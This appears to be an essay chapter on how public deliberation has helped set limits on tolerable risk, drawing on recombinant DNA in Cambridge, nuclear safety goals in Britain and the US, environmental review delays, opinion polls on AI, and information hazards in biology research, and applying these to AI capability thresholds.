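The board spent more than 100 hours on testimony and discussion over about four months. Its members questioned scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which the scientists could challenge each other. They learned enough to see that the main weakness of the federal guidelines was that they did not bind private companies and that the NIH was overseeing research it also paid for.

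In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. It asked for safety training for laboratory workers and a place for their representatives on each institution's biohazard committee. Researchers would also have to test their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and monitor whether any escaped. The board wrote that decisions about such risks "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment."

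The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977, as Dalton reported at the time in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Their adoption made the federal guidelines legally binding on everyone in the city, including companies. A permanent citizens' group, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, then took over the monitoring. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that by that December, three members of the original board were advising the committee on how to do this.

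Scientists on both sides respected the result. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had done a "very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, was also impressed. Their agreement is better evidence than a survey of the board's own members would be, because Wald had lost the argument.

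It is less clear that the extra rules made anyone safer. The feared epidemics never came. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reports that by December 1977 the NIH was already holding a meeting on whether to relax its guidelines. In hindsight, the federal precautions were probably more than enough, but nobody knew that in 1976. The board's most useful addition was to bring private companies under the rules, which would have mattered a great deal if the danger had been real.

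The moratorium lasted seven months, four more than the council had first planned. Harvard had not finished its P3 laboratory, so the moratorium stopped less work there than one might expect from the dispute. Still, some scientists lost time in a competitive field. Tom Maniatis, a molecular biologist at Harvard who needed such facilities, moved his work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York and then to the California Institute of Technology. The harm to the city did not last long. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the area became one of the industry's main centres.

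The delay did little harm because it stopped only the riskier experiments and protected the public while the board studied the question. The board also worked faster than the other bodies involved. Experts had taken 23 months to write the guidelines. Over several years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

### Where the time goes

Involve's *Impact of participation* points out that the costs of participation have been studied far less than its benefits. A fairer estimate of the delay would count only the stages that exist because of participation, since the others would take time anyway. Critics often blame the public for the whole time a decision takes.

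| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Cambridge, from the council's vote to the city manager's plan for a board | About one month |
| Hearing evidence and deliberating | The Cambridge board | About four months |
| Comment period | Draft of a US environmental impact statement | At least 45 days |
| Redrafting | From the draft of an impact statement to the final version, including the comment period | About 17 months on average |
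| Litigation | US environmental cases that reached an appeal court, from the agency's decision to the end of the case | About four years on average |

Environmental impact statements offer the best official figures. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must write one before it approves a project that could do significant environmental damage. Fewer than 1% of federal environmental reviews are this demanding, according to a 2014 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. But those reviews cover many of the largest pipelines, highways and power projects.

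The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for the environmental review process, studied 1,276 environmental impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. The average time from the official start to the final decision was four and a half years. Some very slow projects raised that average, and the median was three and a half years. A quarter took more than six years.

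Agencies spent about 58% of that time preparing the first full draft. The public could comment early on what the draft should cover, but most of the work at this stage was technical. Agencies then had to accept comments on the draft for at least 45 days, which is less than 3% of the average total. Answering the comments and revising the document took much longer. The whole period between the draft and the final version was about a third of the total, so comments on the draft could account for no more than that.

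Staffing seems to explain much of the rest, since an agency without enough staff is slow whether or not it consults anyone. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (2022), John Ruple and colleagues examined about 41,000 US Forest Service decisions. They found that delays often came from small budgets, staff turnover, slow replies from companies seeking permits and the demands of other laws. A less rigorous type of review often did not lead to a faster decision.

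Lawsuits can add years more. The Breakthrough Institute, a research centre that favours faster building, studied 387 environmental cases that reached federal appeal courts between 2013 and 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024). The cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency's decision. Agencies won about 80% of them, so most of these challenges delayed or threatened a project without showing that the agency had broken the law. The 4.2-year average covers only appealed disputes, and most decisions never reach a court.

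Lawsuits also affect agencies that nobody has sued. Officials who expect a challenge study every conceivable effect so that a judge can't fault them for leaving one out, and final statements came to average more than 600 pages. The public's right to sue therefore indirectly adds to the time spent on the first draft. Nobody has measured how much, so it is hard to say exactly how much delay participation causes.

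The United States has since tried to shorten the process. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for most impact statements. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies' environmental reviews, and the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, including the 45-day minimum for comments. If the older figures are a guide, limiting lawsuits will save more time than dropping the comment period.

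The legal scholar Cary Coglianese found in *Assessing Consensus* (1997) that negotiating rules with opponents in advance, which is meant to help avoid court, saved the EPA little time and did not reduce lawsuits. Timing may matter more than the type of meeting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation IS the Ingenuity We Need* advises agencies to consult people while the options are still open. A comment that arrives after two years of drafting can only add work or have no effect.

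### The "procedure fetish"

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued influentially against adding more procedure in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He argues that American lawyers tend to assume hearings, comment periods and court review make government more legitimate and protect it from powerful interests. Each requirement seems reasonable by itself, so reformers keep adding them and rarely ask how the total affects an agency's ability to act.

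Bagley doubts both assumptions. He argues that people judge a government largely by whether it solves their problems, and that few of them know which procedures it followed. Powerful interests also benefit from complicated procedures, because they can afford the lawyers and experts needed to use them. An agency can usually do nothing without holding a hearing, so additional procedure favours the status quo. This is a serious drawback when a dangerous activity will continue unless the agency acts. Bagley would keep some procedure, but he thinks its defenders should have to show that each requirement is worth the trouble.

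Defenders of procedure reply that the delay may be smaller than critics think. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found little evidence that procedural requirements had slowed federal rule-making. Procedure can also stop a government from removing protections in a hurry. In 1983 the Supreme Court blocked the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not given adequate reasons for it.

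People also seem to value participation more than Bagley suggests. In survey experiments with more than 5,800 Americans, respondents thought better of agencies that invited the public to take part, even when participation made the process longer. The largest gains came from structured deliberation and from reaching out to groups that rarely take part, both of which go beyond the usual request for written comments. But the respondents were reading short descriptions of imaginary decisions, and faced no real danger that could grow during a delay.

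Bagley's critique is strongest against the forms of participation that demand the least of participants. A comment period is easy to require and to ignore, and it gives people grounds to sue if officials don't answer their comments. The Cambridge board demanded much more of its members but still answered the council's question within months.

### Who takes part when anyone can

An open invitation rarely attracts a cross-section of the public. Political scientist Katherine Levine Einstein and her colleagues studied who spoke at meetings about new housing in the Boston area. Planetizen's *The Consequences of Community Engagement* (2021) notes that the speakers were more likely than their neighbours to be white. They were also more likely to be older and to own their homes. Almost two-thirds opposed the housing and only about 15% supported it. The people who might have moved into the new homes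 often lived elsewhere and had no reason to attend.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined written comments on 40 federal rules and found that businesses had sent more than half of them. Agencies also tended to change their rules as businesses wanted. This doesn't prove improper influence, because companies may have offered better evidence. But a regulator that relied on open comments to set a capability threshold would hear mostly from organisations with money at stake.

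Environmental groups can also dominate open processes. Non-profit organisations brought 72% of the appeals in the Breakthrough Institute's study. Whether this counts as capture depends partly on how accurately the groups represent other people's interests. They may protect thousands of residents who couldn't afford a lawyer when they sue over a harmful pipeline, but only a few people's view when they sue over a solar farm.

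The National Academies panel suggests that agencies can reduce the imbalance by choosing participants deliberately, since processes open to everyone tend to attract well-organised interests. Cambridge's city manager did this by excluding people with a stake in the research. However, an official who wanted a particular answer could choose people likely to give it. Drawing names by lot makes that harder, although someone still has to choose which experts the participants hear.

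### The experiment that never flew

Participation can also end a project without settling the question behind it. In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon 20 kilometres above the ground. They wanted to learn how the particles behave, because a much larger quantity might cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in June 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust.

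In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups asked for Harvard's balloon flight to be cancelled. They said that nobody had consulted them and that the technology itself was too dangerous to develop. In March the project's independent advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

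The cancellation removed almost no direct danger, since two kilograms of dust would have had no noticeable effect on the climate. Opponents worried mainly about what the research could lead to. Governments might cut emissions more slowly if they expected a cheap way to cool the planet, and temperatures could rise very quickly if a large cooling programme suddenly stopped. Anyone who thinks small experiments make such a programme more likely can reasonably see a safety benefit in cancelling this one. But the experiment might have revealed dangers, such as damage to the ozone layer, that would have strengthened the case against using the technology.

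Less cautious groups went ahead. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico containing sulphur dioxide without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. The objections in Sweden stopped a university team that had accepted independent oversight and planned to publish its results, but they could not stop companies that had done neither.

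Safety probably gained little from this. The organisers consulted local people only after choosing a place and a date, so residents could do little except object. No public body had promised a decision by a set date, and the postponement became a cancellation by default. In Cambridge, by contrast, the council asked its board a specific question, stopped the riskier work throughout the city while it waited, and then voted on the answer.

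## How publics have set limits on tolerable risk

Nobody asked the Cambridge board to quantify the danger when it let a laboratory go ahead under extra conditions. In the 1980s, nuclear regulators in Britain and the United States tried to specify how much risk people should have to live with, which is the first of the five steps in a threshold decision. Both invited public comment but relied mostly on specialists to choose the numbers.

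### Sizewell B and the tolerability of risk

In the early 1980s Britain's state electricity company applied to build the Sizewell B nuclear reactor on the Suffolk coast. The public inquiry ran from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Sir Frank Layfield, the barrister in charge, concluded that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and asked the safety regulator to publish guidelines that the public, experts and Parliament could debate.

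The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responded to Layfield's report with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. Until Layfield's report, officials had generally left industrial risk to experts. Some of those experts thought the numbers were too difficult for most people, and others thought a public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not bother anyone. The HSE disagreed and wrote its document for general readers. For instance, it compared a one-in-a-million chance to picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar.

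HSE called a risk tolerable when people live with it for some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it, and acceptable when they are content to leave it as it is. If a risk falls between the highest tolerable level and the broadly acceptable level, a company must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, taking the cost into account.

| Annual risk of death | What it means | Where the number came from |
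|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest tolerable risk for workers | About the most that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Highest tolerable risk to a member of the public from any large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear power stations | A proposal from a later public inquiry |
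| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which rarely changes how people behave |

These figures combine evidence with judgement. HSE could look up how many miners and roofers died at work, but it had to decide for itself whether the public's limit should be a tenth of the workers' limit, a fifth or a hundredth.

A group of HSE officials, led by the director general, wrote the document with advice from seven outside specialists. HSE published it on 4 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, and the public could then comment. A later entry gives 6 May as the deadline, so people had three months to respond.

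A second public inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the document closely. Michael Barnes, the barrister who led it, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public, and HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE turned down his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker, because a company could change its average by counting different workers. The benchmark for the public was ten times stricter than the general limit, and was the clearest effect of public scrutiny on the numbers. Barnes had spent months hearing evidence, but no sample of ordinary citizens ever deliberated on the figures.

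HSE published its first figures for tolerable risk five years after the Sizewell inquiry opened, and revised them four years later. The government had approved Sizewell B in March 1987, almost a year before the first figures appeared, so the debate about tolerable risk neither delayed the reactor nor influenced the decision to build it.

The limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million have lasted for more than thirty years, but who sets them may change. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the British government, criticises an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" and recommends that the government, instead of individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The government has accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.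 Voters could then hold ministers responsible for the number, but the change does not require ministers to ask the public what it should be.

### The American safety goals

American law has required "adequate protection" from nuclear accidents since 1954, but Congress let the regulator decide what that meant. Engineers had no good way to estimate how likely a serious accident was until a major government study provided one in 1975. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within two months, an expert committee that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that the agency set numerical safety goals.

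The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the first draft the committee produced in October 1980. One limit in the draft was based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two. Although the committee made the first attempt, it considered choosing such limits mainly a social and political task.

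The NRC held two workshops in 1981, in California and West Virginia, for people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft policy for comment in February 1982, revised it in March 1983, tried it out for two years and adopted the final version in August 1986. The process took just over seven years from the committee's first recommendation, while reactors kept operating under the existing regulations.

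The final policy begins with two goals in ordinary language. People near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. Two numbers support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
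- For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

With American death rates, these limits come to roughly 1 in 2 million a year for quick deaths and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

Years of consultation did not change the goals' 0.1% figure, which was already in the 1982 draft. But after comments from the public, industry and its own advisers, the NRC made the policy less demanding. It dropped a requirement to make the risk to society as low as reasonably achievable, and it stopped using its cost-benefit test to look for improvements at plants that already met the goals. The final version made the cancer limit stricter by averaging the risk over people within 10 miles instead of 50, but NRC staff and the expert committee proposed that change.

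The NRC was still using the two health limits to guide its decisions in 2025, although it has never treated them as conditions for a licence. In 1990 the commissioners ruled that estimates of accident risk were too uncertain for that. The NRC has since written new rules for licensing advanced reactors. It changed a proposal about health objectives before issuing the final version, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The draft received 158 comments, including some from the reactor company Westinghouse and the industry's trade association. As with the environmental rules, organisations with a direct interest in the result responded to the open invitation to comment.

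### Who experts think should set the limits for AI

AI companies have mostly set their own limits without consulting the public, and few specialists think that is right. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 379 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 responded. The experts, who came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

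The experts firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone, with an average score of −1.43. They also disliked governments setting them alone (−0.42) and were neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03). They preferred panels that also included academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

The experts were less enthusiastic about the general public. When asked who should contribute to the decision, they rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43), followed by civil society organisations (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and the public (0.66). On balance they still favoured public input, but they more strongly favoured input from the companies whose products the thresholds would restrict. This is odd, because the same experts agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts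 of interest can influence the process. Some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute.

People's preferences also came last among four possible foundations for a risk threshold, scoring −0.02, compared with 0.63 for expert opinion, 0.61 for limits from other industries and 0.59 for cost-benefit analysis. However, the question concerned "revealed preferences", meaning the risks people appear to accept in everyday activities such as driving. An expert could reject that method and still want to ask people what they think. The experts were also slightly inconsistent in rating limits from other industries well above revealed preferences, because HSE based its nuclear limits partly on the risks that workers and drivers already took.

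Schuett's team also ran a public consultation on a website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It was open for more than two months in 2024 and drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. The organisers advertised it through a blog post, emails and LinkedIn. Participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers. They were more a second group of specialists than a sample of the public, so the consultation provides very little evidence of what ordinary people would tolerate.

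### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach a much wider group. The University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), an article by the survey's lead researcher, reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Most (80%) would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

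The figure of 4,000 in the article's title compares aviation with forecasters' estimates of the danger from AI. The aviation figure, a 1 in 30 million chance of death, is for a single flight, while the forecasts (a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe) cover the period up to 2100. The gap would be very large under any reasonable conversion between the two, but its exact size means little because it depends on the conversion used.

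American pollsters have asked a simpler question, about how fast AI is moving. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 and includes their wording.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January, 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly, too slowly", or at the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% about right |
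| CBS News/YouGov, September, 2,051 adults | What US companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace |
| Quinnipiac University, September, 1,202 adults | Whether companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down until then, keep going or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace |
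| AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", "not developing fast enough" or going at the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right |
| The Economist/YouGov, October, 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right |

### How far the answers depend on the question

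The CBS and Quinnipiac polls finished nine days apart, but 55% of Americans in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. The share who wanted a complete stop was more than twice as high in the Quinnipiac poll. Sampling error can't explain a 22-point gap. Quinnipiac's question mentioned "powerful" systems and offered a pause lasting only until someone could check their safety, which sounds more reasonable than stopping indefinitely. The polls also used different methods, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

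The wording of a poll question can change which side has a majority. In a CBS poll, 41% of Republicans said that companies should stop or slow down, but 59% told The Economist's pollsters that AI was advancing too quickly. Australian polls show similar differences. The Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence* found that 64% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, while the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) put the figure at 46%.

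Many people may not have a settled opinion for a poll to measure. In a September 2026 poll for a new group led by the politician Alex Bores, voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The same voters agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, but the alternative they were given was billionaires in Silicon Valley. A choice between the public and an expert regulator would have been a harder test of their support for public control.

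Asking people about catastrophe also prompts them to think about it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) let more than 4,000 AI researchers describe their greatest worry in their own words, and only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. They criticise earlier surveys that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction, because such questions hide how uncertain and varied the answers are. The same caution applies to the Australian results, which also rely on percentages supplied by the researchers. But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how much risk they would tolerate, since someone who worries most about losing a job could still refuse a 1% risk of extinction.

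Survey answers about very small probabilities are also hard to interpret. People often say they would pay almost as much for a small reduction in risk as for one ten times larger, so their answers may show that they want more safety but not how much. When Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians in October 2025 whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades, 75% said no. Some may have meant that the risk was zero, and others that it was too small to count. A 2% risk could easily seem that small, although it is 20,000 times the annual risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

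The Australian survey may show the same difficulty. If 94% of respondents expect aviation-level safety and only half refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, at least 44% expect that level of safety but did not refuse the risk, which is 300,000 times the risk of dying on a single flight. Their answers may be consistent, because the second question offered them enormous benefits, and HSE's definition of a tolerable risk also depends on what people get in return. A survey that asks about safety without mentioning benefits is likely to produce a limit that people would relax once they saw what benefits they would have to give up.

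Pollsters can test whether support for a delay depends on the size of the risk by giving different groups different numbers. Suppose they tell one group that a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and another that it would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.05%. If 80% of each group supported the delay, that figure would be of little use for setting a threshold.

### What people do, and what they might decide after discussion

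Behaviour is a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk people accept from AI, although economists often trust it more than survey answers, since people can support a ten-year delay on a questionnaire without giving anything up. A miner gets paid for taking a risk and may have few other jobs to choose from. HSE found that people want dangers imposed by others to be far smaller than the ones they choose for themselves, and nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. A person who stops using a chatbot remains just as exposed to an engineered pandemic, so using AI every day doesn't show that someone accepts the danger.

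Discussion might produce better answers than either method, though there is little evidence on whether it would lead people to accept more risk or less. After months of evidence, the Cambridge board supported the research, while the Hinkley Point inquiry recommended a stricter limit for new reactors. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from AI (disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime), but 36% of the public saw no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. Citizens who learned more might therefore change their minds about the benefits more than the harms, and tolerate more risk. They might also conclude that researchers are too optimistic about their own field.

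The surveys are good evidence that most Americans and Australians want more caution than they think they are getting. All five American polls found a majority for that view, despite differences in wording. But a capability threshold eventually needs a specific number, and the surveys are weak evidence for any particular one.

### Turning a tolerable risk into a capability threshold

Even with a numerical risk limit that everybody supported, an evaluator would not know when to stop a model's release. The NRC had the same problem after 1986. An inspector can't observe a 0.1% increase in someone's risk of cancer, so the agency's experts had to work backwards from deaths to releases of radiation, and from releases to failures inside the reactor.

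The NRC's 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, but it didn't define a large release. After working on a definition for several years, staff reported in 1993 that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million figure, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits it was supposed to represent. The NRC gave up on a definition and used two simpler targets. Serious damage to the core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents.

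Converting a tolerable risk into a technical limit is at least as difficult for AI. Suppose a citizens' assembly would tolerate an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model enables a mass-casualty biological attack. If experts believe that ten people a year would seriously try, the model may raise each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000. If a hundred would try, the limit falls to 1 in a million. If filters on the model's answers stop 90% of attempts, either limit becomes ten times higher.

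No experiment can measure such a small effect directly, so evaluators have to estimate it from tests of the separate steps of an attack. Nuclear engineers at least had records of how often pumps and valves failed, but HSE still allowed for its calculations of a large accident being wrong by up to a factor of ten, mainly because of human error.

AI experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds are difficult to set because reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and that existing tests of models have serious limits (1.21). They were neutral on average (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release.

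Experts can also change the limit by accident while converting it. The NRC's advisory committee warned that a technical target could become so strict that it amounted to a new policy, as almost happened with the large release. An AI company could just as easily make the opposite error, for example by assuming that very few people would attempt an attack. The assembly's figure of 1 in 10,000 would still appear in the company's framework, but the model would be more dangerous than the assembly had agreed to. Publishing the main assumptions with the threshold, if it is safe to do so, would let outside experts catch such errors.

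## Deliberating about information that is dangerous to share

Nuclear regulators could publish their figures for tolerable risk because knowing the odds of a reactor accident didn't help anyone cause one. In biology, and sometimes in AI, a full explanation of a danger may help someone cause it. But if officials withhold the explanation, people can't tell whether they are trying to prevent an attack or avoid criticism. The fullest test of this problem came from two papers on bird flu describing experiments that had already succeeded.

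### What makes information hazardous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) categorizes true information that is dangerous to spread. Some of the categories help show what a public debate can leave out. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, and people can discuss the pathogen without sharing the sequence. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the importance of facts that are already available, which is hard to avoid in a public consultation.

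In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) describes a case in which attention spread hazardous information. After scientists published their methods for assembling horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, journalists spelled out the implications for a much larger audience.

Biosecurity rules mostly control materials, such as viruses. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that these rules are poorly suited to knowledge, which a laboratory can't take back after publishing it. Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists look for hazards before they start an experiment, and consider how much the results would help people with good intentions and people with bad ones. They say scientists should then release the information in the way that most disadvantages people with bad intentions.

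### The bird-flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. That year two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The NIH helped fund both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

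The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. Most of the board's members were scientists, but it also included specialists in security and law. The board could only advise. In December 2011 the government announced that the board had unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

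In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments to give governments and scientists time to discuss them. The World Health Organization then invited 22 people, mostly flu researchers and public health officials, to a private meeting in Geneva. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

Publishing only part of the work was also difficult. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for, but nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the full text. American officials doubted they could build one quickly under export-control and freedom-of-information laws. Complete secrecy was already impossible, since Fouchier had described the results at a conference in Malta the previous September.

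The board met again in closed session at the end of March to consider revised papers and a classified briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12–6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had once called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but his revised paper made it clearer that the virus spread less easily than pandemic flu and that ferrets which caught it through the air did not die. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board who opposed publication, complained to the NIH that officials had planned the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

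*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board's first advice. The voluntary halt lasted a year instead of 60 days. The delay did little obvious harm, because the research had stopped and no pandemic was under way. It gave the authors time to correct a misunderstanding, and the government used it to write its first policy for reviewing such research at the funding stage.

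No panel of ordinary citizens took part, although a pandemic would have threatened everyone. Citizens probably couldn't have added much by then, because the experiments were finished and the only remaining decision was what to do with the results. Esvelt argues that experts should discuss safety before a hazardous publication but tend to do so afterward. A discussion of the planned experiments could have included many more people, because there would have been no recipe to hide.

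### From a funding pause to a funding ban

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the bird-flu experiments became its best-known example. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10.

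This time the government consulted more openly. The biosecurity board held public meetings, the National Academies organised two symposia, and the NIH commissioned an ethical analysis and a risk-benefit study of more than 1,000 pages. The participants were still mainly scientists and policy specialists, but anyone could read the arguments. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals.

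Three years of fairly open discussion had produced that system, but the department applied it in private. It did not name the members of its review committee or publish their reasons. In February 2019, *Science* reported that the committee had approved flu experiments by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Tom Inglesby objected that the public had no way to know why.

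The government issued a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it and stop federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write the new policy with the funding agencies. They missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

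The administration released the policy on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Public consultation can't explain the delay, because the 2025 order had not asked for any. The order had suspended federal funding for the most worrying work, so the delay did not leave that work running, though useful research may have stopped too. The suspension continues until agencies have the new review system in place.

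*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more contagious, if the result could seriously harm society. Such harm can include an information hazard, so a project could be ineligible for funding because of what it would teach people. A single national body must review borderline proposals, within 90 days where practicable or 30 in urgent cases. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new approach can cover unforeseen dangers, but outsiders will find it harder to check because it depends on reviewers' judgement rather than a list they can look up.

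The national review body will consist of officials and specialists. It must name its members and report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out material that could compromise security, commercial confidentiality or intellectual property. This is more open than the 2017 system, but an expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked who would choose the members.

Each research institution must also set up a review group of at least five experts. The policy only encourages institutions to add people from the local community, whereas the NIH's rules for recombinant DNA have long required outside members on biosafety committees. Institutions that take no federal money can ignore the new rules, because binding everyone would require an act of Congress. Cambridge closed this gap for laboratories in the city in 1977.

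### A public warning and a hidden accident

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the claim. Some of them had hoped to create mirror cells. The group thought such cells were at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to create them without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

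The warning was an idea hazard, since it alerted potential attackers to a weapon they may never have considered. But an attacker couldn't use the idea without years of further research, most of which would have to come from well-meaning scientists who needed funding. Publicity could reach those scientists and their funders long before it was useful to an attacker. It also let other biologists challenge the evidence, which they could not have done if the warning had gone confidentially to governments.

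Nineteen months later, the new US policy included the creation of mirror organisms in its definition of research that agencies may not fund. That clause probably would not exist without the 2024 warning. The bird-flu board had faced a much harder choice, because by the time it met, there was already a working method to publish or withhold.

Secrecy can also hide a danger that people need to know about. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the accident would also have exposed an illegal programme.

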